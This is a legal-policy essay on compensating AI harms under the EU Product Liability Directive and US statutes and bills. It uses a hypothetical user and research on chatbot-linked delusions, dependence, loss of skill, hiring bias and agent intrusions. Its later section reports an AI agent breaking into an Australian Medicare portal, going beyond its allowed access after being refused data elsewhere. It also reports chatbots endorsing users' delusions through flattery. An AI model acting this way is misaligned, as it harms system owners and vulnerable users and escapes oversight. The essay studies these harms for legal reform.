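The European Union's 2024 directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products and expressly includes software. It applies whether companies charge for their software or give it away, but not to free and open-source software developed outside commercial activity. A company cannot use its terms of service to exclude this liability. European courts will therefore avoid most of the argument American courts are having over whether a chatbot is a product.

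The directive covers only products placed on the market or put into service on or after 9 December 2026. The EU corrected the text in May 2026 to include products released on 9 December itself. The 1985 directive still governs earlier products. Ruth stopped using her chatbot in December 2025, so the new rules cannot help her.

To see how they work, suppose she lives in Germany and everything happens three years later. Her app first goes on the market in January 2027, and she uses it until December 2028. A doctor diagnoses her with a psychotic illness in March 2030 and tells her in June 2032 that the chatbot probably caused it. In September 2033 she reads that the company ignored warnings about the app.

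### Ruth's injury and her evidence

Article 6 covers three kinds of damage: death and personal injury, damage to property not used exclusively for work, and destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", and the directive's introductory text refers to the World Health Organization's classification of diseases as a guide. Ruth's psychotic illness clearly qualifies. She could claim for lost earnings and treatment costs, and for her suffering if German law allows it.

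Grief over the app's withdrawal probably would not qualify. The WHO's classification includes prolonged grief disorder, but defines it as a reaction to the death of someone close. If losing the chatbot caused diagnosable depression, she would have damage within Article 6. She would then have to argue that withdrawing the chatbot made it defective, which seems unlikely to succeed.

Financial loss alone does not count either. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of JPMorgan, which leaves customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent, and explains that the directive would not change this. Discrimination and invasion of privacy also do not count by themselves, so a rejected job applicant would need to rely on another law.

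Article 9 gives Ruth access to the company's evidence if she first offers enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, perhaps her own copies of some conversations and a letter from her doctor. The court must then require the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Judges can protect trade secrets and order the company to present technical material in a form people can understand. Such access is a considerable change in countries where claimants have had little access to a defendant's files. The company can also ask for evidence from Ruth, such as medical records about her earlier depression.

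She would have less trouble finding the right defendant. If the app used models from three developers and kept no record of which one answered, she could sue the app's manufacturer, which is liable for defective components it built into the app. She would still have to prove that a defective component caused her injury, but not which developer supplied it.

### What the court can presume

Article 10 still requires the claimant to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but it adds five rebuttable presumptions.

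| What the court presumes | What Ruth must show | Her likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Defect, under 10(2)(a) | The company failed to disclose relevant evidence | The company may no longer have the evidence |
| Defect, under 10(2)(b) | The app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage | Few such rules may apply to companion chatbots |
| Defect, under 10(2)(c) | An obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage | A chatbot that agrees with its user may be working as designed |
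| Causal link, under 10(3) | The app is defective, and her illness is typical of that defect | Researchers may not know which illnesses are typical |
| Defect, causal link or both, under 10(4) | Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, and what she alleges is likely | Her lost job and earlier depression offer another explanation |

The presumption for failure to disclose depends on evidence "at the defendant's disposal". If the company deleted its logs after 30 days under a routine policy, it can say it has nothing to disclose. A court might be less forgiving if the company deleted them after Ruth complained. Claimants therefore have a strong reason to ask for evidence early and to save their own conversations.

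Suppose instead that the company has test results and refuses to hand them over. The court presumes that the chatbot was defective, for example because it encouraged delusions. Ruth could then argue that psychosis is a typical result of such a defect, so the court should also presume the causal link under Article 10(3). She might win without directly proving the defect or the causal link. The company would reply that Article 10(3) applies only where someone has "established" a defect, and that presuming one does not establish it. The EU's Court of Justice may eventually have to decide.

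Article 10(4) is the presumption most obviously suited to AI. Ruth must still show that a defect or a causal link is likely, and the article does not define "likely". If it means more probable than not, the presumption would add little in England, where that is already the standard of proof. It would matter more in Germany, where a judge normally has to be convinced of a fact beyond serious doubt. A patient whose illness has a 54.5 per cent chance of being due to a chatbot would usually lose there at present, but could win under Article 10(4). A patient with a 37.5 per cent chance would probably lose with or without the presumption.

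The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Ruth's medical history would probably be its best evidence, as K.G.M.'s home life was for Meta. The directive also lets courts reduce her compensation if she was partly at fault, but not because someone else, such as the employer who dismissed her, contributed to the damage.

### Defects nobody could have discovered

Under Article 11(1)(e), a company escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. That time includes the period when the company controls the product, so a developer that can still update its chatbot probably has to keep up with research for as long as it runs the service. The developer also cannot escape liability by arguing that the chatbot became defective only after launch if one of its own updates, or its failure to supply a necessary one,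 caused the defect.

Courts have applied this test strictly. In 1997 the Court of Justice held, under the old directive, that the standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, regardless of usual industry practice. In 2001 an English judge considered claims by more than 100 people infected with hepatitis C through blood transfusions. Doctors had known that some donated blood carried the virus but could not test for it. The judge held that the defence does not protect a producer that knows about a risk but cannot tell which units are affected. By the same reasoning, a developer that knows its chatbot sometimes encourages delusions could not use the defence on the ground that it was unable to predict in which conversations this would happen.

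A company might still benefit from the defence by never studying how its chatbot affects users. Courts can prevent this by reading "could be discovered" literally, so that a defect counts as discoverable if comparing two versions of the chatbot would have revealed it, even if nobody made the comparison.

Countries can also remove the defence. According to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), Finland will continue to do without it, while Germany keeps it except for products of genetic engineering. A Finnish user could therefore win a case over an undiscoverable defect that a German user would lose.

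### Ruth's deadlines

Article 16 gives a claimant three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the identity of a company that is liable. This is more generous than the American federal rule in *Kubrick*, under which the time limit can start running before the victim learns that anyone was at fault. Ruth's doctor named the chatbot in June 2032, but if Ruth could not reasonably have known that it was defective until September 2033, she has until September 2036 to sue. A court might start the three years earlier if newspapers had already reported the app's faults.

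Article 17 adds a final cut-off ten years after the product went on the market, which for Ruth is January 2037. In her story, the first scientific study linking such chatbots to her illness now appears in May 2037, four months too late. The cut-off extends to 25 years for a person who could not sue within ten because her injury was latent. Ruth became ill in 2030, so the extension does not apply to her. If she had first become ill in 2038, she could have sued until January 2052.

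If the ten years run from the launch in January 2027, someone who first uses the app in January 2036 has only a year before her rights expire. The period starts again after a "substantial modification", generally a change to the product's performance or purpose that the manufacturer did not foresee in its original risk assessment and that increases or alters the danger. Replacing the model might qualify, but a minor update would not. The same question will arise about chatbots already on sale before December 2026, whose developers may argue that the old directive still applies however many times they have replaced the model.

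### Countries that are late

Each member state has to write the directive into national law by 9 December 2026. Reed Smith counted three that had done so by August: Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania. It found no public sign of progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain. The German parliament passed its law in October, according to *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026), a press release from the governing coalition. Austria will almost certainly miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026) points out in *Neue Produkthaftung* that its government had not sent a bill to parliament by 4 December.

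An EU directive binds governments, so a private claimant cannot enforce it against a company until her country has passed a law to implement it. An Austrian who starts using a new chatbot on 10 December would have to rely on the existing Austrian statute, which judges must interpret in line with the directive as far as the statute's wording permits. If that left her without compensation, she might be able to sue the Austrian state for her loss.

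National laws will also differ, although the directive generally forbids countries from adopting stricter or more lenient rules. Finland and Sweden have proposed wording that would make it easier for claimants to show that proof is too difficult. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the Dutch bill does not expressly require psychological harm to be medically recognised. A Dutch judge might still read that requirement into the law. If not, the Netherlands could recognise some injuries that Germany does not, and companies would probably ask the Court of Justice to intervene.

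### The directive the EU abandoned

In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive alongside the product liability reform. It dealt with claims based on fault, whereas the product directive deals with defects. It left national law to decide which kinds of damage counted, so it could have helped people with losses outside Article 6, including discrimination and financial loss. Claimants could also have used it against a business that misused an AI system made by someone else.

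The proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, even before a lawsuit began. It also contained a rebuttable presumption of causation. Suppose an employer uses software to select job applicants, ignores the instructions for checking its results, and the software rejects a qualified woman. If she proved that the employer had broken its legal duty and that this was reasonably likely to have influenced the result, the court would generally have presumed that the breach led to the rejection. She would still have had to prove that the rejection caused her loss.

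Ruth would have gained much less from it. The presumption linked a company's fault to its system's output, but it did not link that output to the victim's injury. Even if the court had presumed that careless testing led to the chatbot's replies, Ruth would still have had to prove that the replies caused her breakdown. Article 10 of the product directive goes further on that point.

The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. It returned to the agenda after AI agents broke into outside companies' systems in 2026. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October, Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which everyone expects the manufacturer to pay. Arba Kokalari, a Swedish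 conservative, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the Commission's technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, also considers the act sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

Kokalari's answer does not address compensation. The AI Act lets regulators investigate and fine developers, but it gives an injured person no general right to damages. The EU has also delayed a core part of the Act, so claimants will have fewer breaches of mandatory rules to rely on under Article 10(2)(b) of the Product Liability Directive.

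### Statutes and bills in the United States

AB 316, one of two relevant California laws in force since 1 January 2026, prevents anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in court that the system caused the harm autonomously. Defendants can still raise other defences, including that they did not cause the harm or could not have foreseen it. Few judges would have accepted the autonomy argument anyway, so the law mainly saves claimants the trouble of answering it.

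SB 243 regulates companion chatbots. Operators must tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise, and must have a procedure for dealing with users who mention suicide. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, the chatbot must remind her at least every three hours to take a break. Anyone injured by a breach can sue for her actual loss or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

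The statute's fixed sum of $1,000 per violation could help someone whose loss is hard to price. Suppose a chatbot fails to give a 15-year-old two reminders a day for 100 days. If each missed reminder is a separate violation, she could claim $200,000 without putting a figure on her distress. A court might instead treat the whole period as one violation and award $1,000. Either way, she would still have to prove that the missing reminders caused her injury.

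US senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would treat AI systems as products under federal law and let individuals, states and the US attorney general sue developers over unsafe designs and inadequate warnings. Its definition of harm is much wider than the EU's and includes emotional distress, financial and reputational injury, and highly offensive distortion of a person's behaviour. The bill will lapse when the present Congress ends in January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

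Newer proposals focus on AI agents. *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026) describes a bill by Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators civilly and criminally liable when their agents hack into computers. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) covers the draft CLAIM Act by Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, which would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. The act might help people who are harmed by a rogue agent but never agreed to any terms of service.

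### Will Washington override the states?

The federal government has spent a year trying to limit state AI laws, but Congress has not passed a statute limiting them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) describes the attempts. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". In July the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws such as Colorado's AI Act where the two conflict. Colorado had already replaced that act with a weaker one in May, before any court had ruled on challenges from the Justice Department and Elon Musk's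 xAI.

A president cannot repeal a state statute by executive order, as the privacy group EPIC has argued. Congress can override state statutes, and several draft bills would do so. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a House draft from June. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September Senate draft that would have combined an override with a federal duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models.

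The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, is narrower. It would stop states imposing new obligations on developers concerning risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. It would preserve generally applicable law and protections for minors, so ordinary negligence claims and much of SB 243 would survive. In November Trahan, one of its two sponsors, proposed also letting states keep rules stricter than the federal ones. Democrats take control of the House in January, but Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, notes that any bill must also survive a presidential veto. For people suing over chatbots, the most important question is whether a future bill preserves "generally applicable law", because most of their claims depend on it.

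### What the two sides disagree about

The record is mixed on whether courts are too slow, as supporters of statutes often say. Megan Garcia got a ruling seven months after she sued, though it binds no other court. California's SB 243 took effect less than a year after it was introduced, while the EU needed more than four years for its directive.

When judges develop the common law, they usually apply the new rule to the case before them, even if the events happened years earlier. Legislatures mostly make rules for the future. A court could therefore extend negligence to cover what happened to Ruth in 2025, but the EU directive will not apply to a product released that year. Companies object that they cannot plan for a rule that nobody has announced. That objection is fair when the liability is wholly new, but less fair when the duty is not to release software that defrauds people.

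A deeper disagreement is about who has the right to decide. Judges hear from two parties about one injury, so they are poorly placed to work out how a rule would affect a whole industry. This is partly why Iowa's judges left market-share liability to the legislature, and why Lord Hoffmann left lost chances of a cure to Parliament. But a legislature can correct a court's mistake, as Parliament did within three months of *Barker*, while people the legislature ignores have no remedy unless a court will hear them. The steel dressers lost in 1963 because their judges would not act without Parliament, and the new statute came too late for them.

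Both sides also worry about driving useful products off the market. Ramakrishnan's main argument against strict liability is that a developer pays for the harm its model does but receives only a small share of the benefit. Suppose a cheap medical chatbot saves 100 lives a year among people who cannot see a doctor, while its unavoidable mistakes kill ten. If courts value each life at $1 million and the chatbot earns $5 million a year, a company that must pay for every mistake loses $5 million. It would probably withdraw the chatbot, preventing ten deaths a year but leading to 100 others. Under negligence, a careful company would owe nothing and could continue, but the ten families would bear their losses alone.

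The EU directive falls between these results, because it makes a company pay only if its product was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A judge could decide that a chatbot with a low error rate and clear warnings met that standard. The directive therefore threatens useful products less than critics of strict liability suggest, though companies will not know what judges expect until judges have decided some cases.

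Finally, a legislature has to describe injuries that may not yet have a name. An exhaustive list like Article 6 gives companies and insurers certainty, but courts may refuse to go beyond it, as New York courts did with the privacy statute of 1903. The AI LEAD Act's broad definition would leave more room for new injuries, but judges would have to decide what it means to distort someone's behaviour, which is much the same work they would do without a statute.

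The phrase "medically recognised" in Article 6 is a compromise. If doctors identify a new disorder in 2032, the article will cover it without an amendment, but the law then depends on how quickly medicine recognises disorders. The WHO's classification did not include gaming disorder until the edition that took effect in 2022, decades after people began playing video games. The phrase also excludes losses that are not illnesses, such as a student's weakened ability to reason. SB 243 instead defines what a company must do and sets a fixed payment for each breach. Legislators who use this method do not have to name the injury in advance, but they do have to know which conduct to forbid.

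## Which AI harms would still go uncompensated?

Legislators cannot name an injury or forbid the conduct behind it until somebody shows that the injury happens. Researchers have begun to do this for several AI harms, with uneven results. Five examples show where claims would fail: delusions that a chatbot reinforces, emotional dependence on a companion app, loss of skill, automated decisions whose unfairness is visible only across a group, and unnoticed break-ins by AI agents.

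The table shows how a typical claim of each kind fares against the five obstacles, taken in order. The first "No" in each row marks where the claim fails, and the last column gives the older doctrine most likely to help at that point.

| Harm | Does it count as damage? | Would the victim know in time? | Can anyone separate the AI from other causes? | Is the company known? | Can one victim prove her own case? | Older doctrine |
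|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delusions | Yes | Usually | No, in most cases | Yes | Sometimes, from chat logs | Liability to vulnerable victims, in part |
| Dependence | No | Unclear | In experiments | Yes | No | None without a diagnosed illness |
| Loss of skill | No | Unclear | In experiments | Not always | No | English cases on poor schooling |
| Unfair decisions | Yes | Often | Yes, for the group | Usually | No | Burden-shifting in discrimination law |
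| Hidden intrusions | Yes, if they cost money | No | Yes, from the agent's logs | Only if the company admits it | Yes | Discovery rule |

### Delusions

Courts already treat a psychotic illness as damage, so a claimant's main difficulty is proving that the chatbot caused or worsened it. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) examined the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University's medical centre in Nashville. It found 28 patients, or 0.013 per cent, whose psychosis a chatbot had apparently worsened. Seventeen were in their first psychotic episode, but the researchers classed only three as previously healthy people in whom a chatbot had set off new symptoms. They classed 18 as having existing symptoms that a chatbot had amplified.

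Danish researchers found that 38 of nearly 54,000 patients had apparently come to harm, according to Aarhus University's *New research*. That is about five times the American rate, although the Danish count also includes suicidal thoughts and eating disorders. Both teams could find only cases in which a doctor had mentioned chatbots in the notes, so they probably missed many. Neither team compared these patients with similar people who did not use chatbots, so nobody knows how many would have deteriorated anyway.

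Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed 185 reports that users, relatives and friends sent to a support group. They identified delusions in 102, and in 50 of those the chatbot had apparently endorsed the belief. The reports came from people who chose to report harm, and nobody checked the diagnoses, so they cannot show how common the problem is. Many of the cases began in mid-2025, soon after OpenAI released and quickly withdrew an overly flattering chatbot update, but chatbot use was also growing at the time.

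*The Parallel Consultation* points out that "AI-associated psychosis" is a description, not an established diagnosis. A claimant can still sue over the psychosis itself. The rule that protects especially vulnerable victims also helps patients like the 18 in Nashville, but they would have to prove, probably from their chat logs, that the chatbot made their condition worse.

### Emotional dependence

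Someone who depends on a chatbot but has no other illness would probably be unable to prove a recognised psychiatric illness, the first obstacle to a claim. Vasiliu (2026), in *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots*, notes that neither of the main psychiatric classifications, the American DSM-5-TR and the World Health Organization's ICD-11, includes a disorder of chatbot use. Researchers have devised at least seven questionnaires to measure it, but all are at an early stage and their results are hard to compare. One survey classed 17 per cent of about 5,000 Chinese adolescents as dependent on AI, and 24 per cent a semester later, while another found addictive patterns in a third of 248 students in Zimbabwe. *Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Dependence, Anxiety, and Depressive Symptoms in University Students* evaluates a scale that has no clinical cut-off, so a court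 could not use a score on it to decide who is ill.

*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports the best experiment so far, comprising two randomised trials with 3,534 people in total. In the main trial, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the chatbot to seek a relationship with some participants and keep its distance from others. They looked for people who grew sadder each time a conversation ended while liking the chatbot less, which they regarded as a sign of developing dependency. The relationship-seeking versions produced one extra case for every 23 people, or one for every 11 when conversations were about emotional and personal matters. Those versions had no measurable effect on participants' emotional or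 social health.

Even if a court accepted this pattern as an injury, most claimants would fail on causation. The figures imply that about 27 per cent of people who had emotional conversations with a relationship-seeking chatbot showed the pattern, against about 18 per cent in the comparison group. The chance that the design caused any one user's dependency would therefore be about one in three. The experiment would still help a claimant, because the distant version of the model is evidence that a safer design was feasible, and participants came to like that version more as the weeks passed.

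Studies of ordinary use have found small effects or none. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who used it heavily at the start tended to continue, and continued use went with lower well-being, mainly because these users spent less time with other people. The effect was only 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and the explanation may instead be that unhappy people talk to chatbots more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) found that people who used a companion chatbot daily for three weeks were no lonelier than people who played word games.

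These studies do not show that companion apps are safe for everyone, because the average effect can be small even if a few users are seriously injured. But someone with a serious injury will usually have a diagnosis such as depression, and she can sue over that, as K.G.M. did. A user whose only harm is that she cannot stop using the app has no claim under any older doctrine.

### Loss of skill

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, participants worked through 12 fraction problems, and only some of them had access to GPT-5. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it solved 57 per cent of these, against 74 per cent for the others. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded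 people who could not solve the early problems, which the AI could solve for anyone who had it. A second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand, and the gap shrank to 71 against 77 per cent.

These sessions lasted about 15 minutes, so they may have measured a brief loss of effort more than a lasting loss of ability. The most discussed evidence on lasting loss comes from Poland. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how 19 experienced doctors there began using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In procedures without the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, 28.4 per cent of the time before its introduction and 22.4 per cent afterwards. But the study compared different patients at different times, and *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that the number of adenomas found per procedure did not fall significantly.

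A Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres in 28.3 per cent of procedures before they used AI and 27.2 per cent after they stopped, a difference that chance could easily explain. The trial was small and used a slightly different measure, but its results suggest that a fall as large as the Polish one is unlikely among experienced doctors in general.

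Most courts would probably not treat even a lasting loss of skill as damage, but English law has one helpful precedent. In 2000 the House of Lords held that a council could be liable for its psychologist's failure to notice a pupil's dyslexia, and accepted that a poorer education could count as damage. A Californian court had rejected a similar claim in 1976 from a young man who left high school with the reading ability of a ten-year-old, because it thought that too many things affect how much a pupil learns.

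The English case might help a pupil whose school relied on an AI tutor that taught her badly. It would help much less against the maker of a general chatbot, because that company has not taken responsibility for anyone's education. The company could also argue that the user had chosen not to learn. In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, people who asked the AI for answers did worse afterwards than the control group, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group.

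### Unfair decisions

The law already recognises discrimination in automated hiring as an injury and has a way to measure it. American regulators generally suspect discrimination when one group's success rate is less than four-fifths of the most successful group's. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) examined 4 million job applications that one company's algorithms had screened. About 26 per cent of applications from Black applicants and 15 per cent of those from Asian applicants went to positions where the screening disadvantaged their group by American legal standards.

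New York City requires employers to commission yearly bias audits of automated hiring tools, but *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) notes that the required statistics do not show which decisions the bias affected. A rejected applicant therefore cannot tell from them whether she would have got through a fair system. She may not even be able to show that an algorithm assessed her. In *Mobley v. Workday*, more than 15,000 people have joined an age discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens job applications. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday asked the judge on 10 November 2026 to break up the group and said there was no evidence that its AI had scored them. Workday also says that its customers configure the software and make the decisions. Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law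 Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit* reports that claims under Californian law survived an earlier challenge because Workday has its headquarters in California.

Shifting the burden of proof to the company could remove the last obstacle. In 1977 the US Supreme Court held that once the government has proved that an employer routinely discriminated, the employer must show that it had a lawful reason for rejecting each applicant. That case concerned deliberate discrimination, so judges would have to extend it to software that nobody meant to be biased. The extension would be fair where a company can check whether an applicant would have been rejected without the bias. The algorithms Bommasani and colleagues studied always give the same answer to the same application, and the researchers re-ran them to see how applicants would have fared at jobs they had never applied for. A company could likewise run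 a corrected version on each rejected application.

### Intrusions nobody notices

On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened from documents that a minister released to parliament. OpenAI was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent turned to the Medicare site after failing to get unpublished data from another public body. The government later said that the agent had accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*).

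The government did not notice the break-in. OpenAI had recorded it by 12 August, after reviewing billions of past agent runs. It emailed the agency responsible on 10 September, 83 days after the break-in. Staff saw the email the next day, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after it arrived. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had read any patient's records.

Patients therefore have nothing to sue for, but the government had to pay staff to investigate and repair the site. An American statute lets the owner of a computer recover such costs from an intruder if they reach $5,000. The owner has two years to sue, counted from the intrusion or from discovering the damage. The statute generally requires intentional access, which a company could deny if its agent had acted unexpectedly. A larger difficulty is that a discovery rule helps only victims who eventually find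 out. If OpenAI had not reviewed its records, the two years might never have started, but nobody would have known to sue. Even a victim who notices an intrusion may see only an unfamiliar internet address and not know whose agent it was.

### Would new categories of injury help?

Claims for dependence and loss of skill fail because the law has no category for these harms. One response is to create new categories. In *The Six Harms Doctrine*, Dylan Mobley (2026), who is not the claimant in the Workday case, proposes six for injuries from AI that simulates emotion: care wasted on something that cannot return it, damage to a person's capacity for human relationships, gradual psychological decline, exploitation of vulnerable people, crises such as suicide, and measurable change to the brain caused by a chatbot's words. Courts could use these categories in negligence, product liability or consumer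 cases.

Part of the proposal has good support. Mobley argues that people become attached to a chatbot even when they know what it is, so companies should not be able to say that users accepted the risk. In Kirk and colleagues' study, participants mostly saw their chatbot as more of a tool than a friend, yet 44 per cent chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end. The category of physical injury has much weaker support. Vasiliu describes an experiment in which people who wrote essays with ChatGPT showed less connectivity between brain regions, but this could mean that their brains were doing less work, which is not necessarily an injury.

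The categories also differ in how much they add to existing law. Suicide and psychiatric crises already count as damage. Wasted care is new, but it would be hard to distinguish from ordinary disappointment, and Mobley's plan to rely on validated clinical tests would require better tests for dependence than researchers have yet produced. Even if courts accepted a category for damaged relationships, claimants would have to prove causation, and judging by Kirk and colleagues' figures, most could not.

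*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) offers a definition that courts might find easier to use. A companion harms someone if she is worse off than she would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. The paper applies this definition to traits such as a companion's lack of any natural ending and a company's power to discontinue it. Most of its causal claims are untested, as the paper acknowledges, but each concerns a feature that a company could change and a researcher could test. Ruth, whose companion disappeared, would count as harmed if she is worse off than she would have been with some warning and a gradual ending. A duty to provide these would be narrower than a right to compensation for grief, and easier for courts to enforce.

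### Punitive damages for near misses

The law professor Gabriel Weil is concerned with harms too large to compensate. A sufficiently large AI disaster would bankrupt the company that caused it, and no insurer could cover the loss. After human extinction there would be nobody to sue. A developer therefore has too little financial reason to prevent the worst outcomes. Weil thinks sharing liability among the developer, its programmers and the operator would not solve this, because it would increase the total they could pay less than tenfold.

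Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages when a smaller accident exposes the risk of a disaster too large for the developer to compensate. Suppose that releasing a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $10 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, but a developer worth $100 billion can lose only that much, so its expected loss is $10 million. The other $990 million falls on everyone else. If the same flaw also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a $50 million accident, a court could add $9.9 billion in punitive damages when that accident happened. The prospect of those damages would make the developer face the disaster's full expected cost when deciding whether to release the model.

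Weil would also let courts apply strict liability to the training and release of unpredictable AI systems by treating it as an abnormally dangerous activity, like blasting. Under negligence, a claimant has to identify a reasonable precaution that would have prevented her injury, and courts do not normally count refraining from building the system as one.

American constitutional law is an obstacle. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of at least ten times the compensation would be lawful, and the award in this example is 198 times the compensation. A lawyer could answer that in 1993 the court took account of the harm a defendant's conduct might have caused. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malice or recklessness, which Weil's scheme would not require.

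Estimating the chance of disaster is a more serious problem. If the true chance were one in a million, the right award would be $99 million instead of $9.9 billion, and no jury could reliably tell which was correct. Pierce's objection to letting juries decide how much testing is enough applies even more strongly here. Developers would also have a strong reason to conceal small accidents, the ones regulators most need to hear about.

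Weil's proposal is best understood as a way to deter disasters, because the money would go to the victims of the small accident. It also works only if one of those victims has a valid claim. The Medicare break-in is the kind of warning Weil has in mind, but it may have caused too little legally recognised damage to support a lawsuit. The proposal would not help people harmed by dependence or loss of skill.

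### What has to be recorded now

Later claimants will need to know which model they dealt with. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that the direction of racial bias in résumé screening depends on which model the employer uses and how it is prompted. An applicant who tests next year's version might find the opposite bias to the one that affected her. A company would therefore have to keep the old model, its instructions and its settings. Chatbots vary their replies at random, so a claimant like Ruth would also need a record of the conversation.

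A company can preserve old versions of its model without keeping anyone's messages, which matters because storing every intimate conversation for decades would create its own danger. It could also let users download their own conversations, with a note of which version wrote each reply. A reasonable period for keeping the models might be 25 years, based on the EU's final cut-off for latent injuries. Storing a model is cheap compared with training it, though the developer must also protect old models from theft.

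Researchers need much larger studies. If 50 in every 100,000 people develop a psychiatric illness each year, Zhang and colleagues could expect 0.2 cases a year among their 439 users. A study would need hundreds of thousands of people, their consent to link chatbot accounts with medical records, and a similar group of people who rarely use chatbots. Bergson and colleagues want future studies to include chat logs, and Morrin and colleagues want researchers to follow users from before any harm appears. Such studies need to start soon, because people who have never used a chatbot are becoming harder to find.

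Incident reports could fill some of the gap, but the main American reporting laws cover other dangers. California's SB 53 requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days of discovering them. These include deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals it, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, requires large developers to report within 72 hours.

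One user's psychosis would not normally qualify under SB 53, and neither would weaker reasoning in a million users or a biased hiring tool. The Medicare break-in probably would not have qualified either, because nobody was hurt and the damage was small. Neither law requires a company to keep users' conversations or to tell people affected by an incident. California exempts the reports from its public records law, so a victim could not use that law to get a copy. From July 2027, SB 243 will require operators of companion chatbots to report how often they refer users to crisis services. Those reports will count referrals for suicidal thoughts but not for delusions or dependence.

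Data breach laws require organisations to tell people whose personal information has been stolen. They mostly place that duty on the organisation that lost the data, which cannot warn anyone if it has not noticed the theft. A better rule for AI agents would require the developer to tell the owner of any system its agent had entered. A 72-hour deadline running from 12 August, by which time OpenAI had recorded the Medicare break-in, would have brought the warning forward from 10 September to 15 August. It would not have shortened the eight weeks before that, so the rule would also need to require developers to check what their agents have done.
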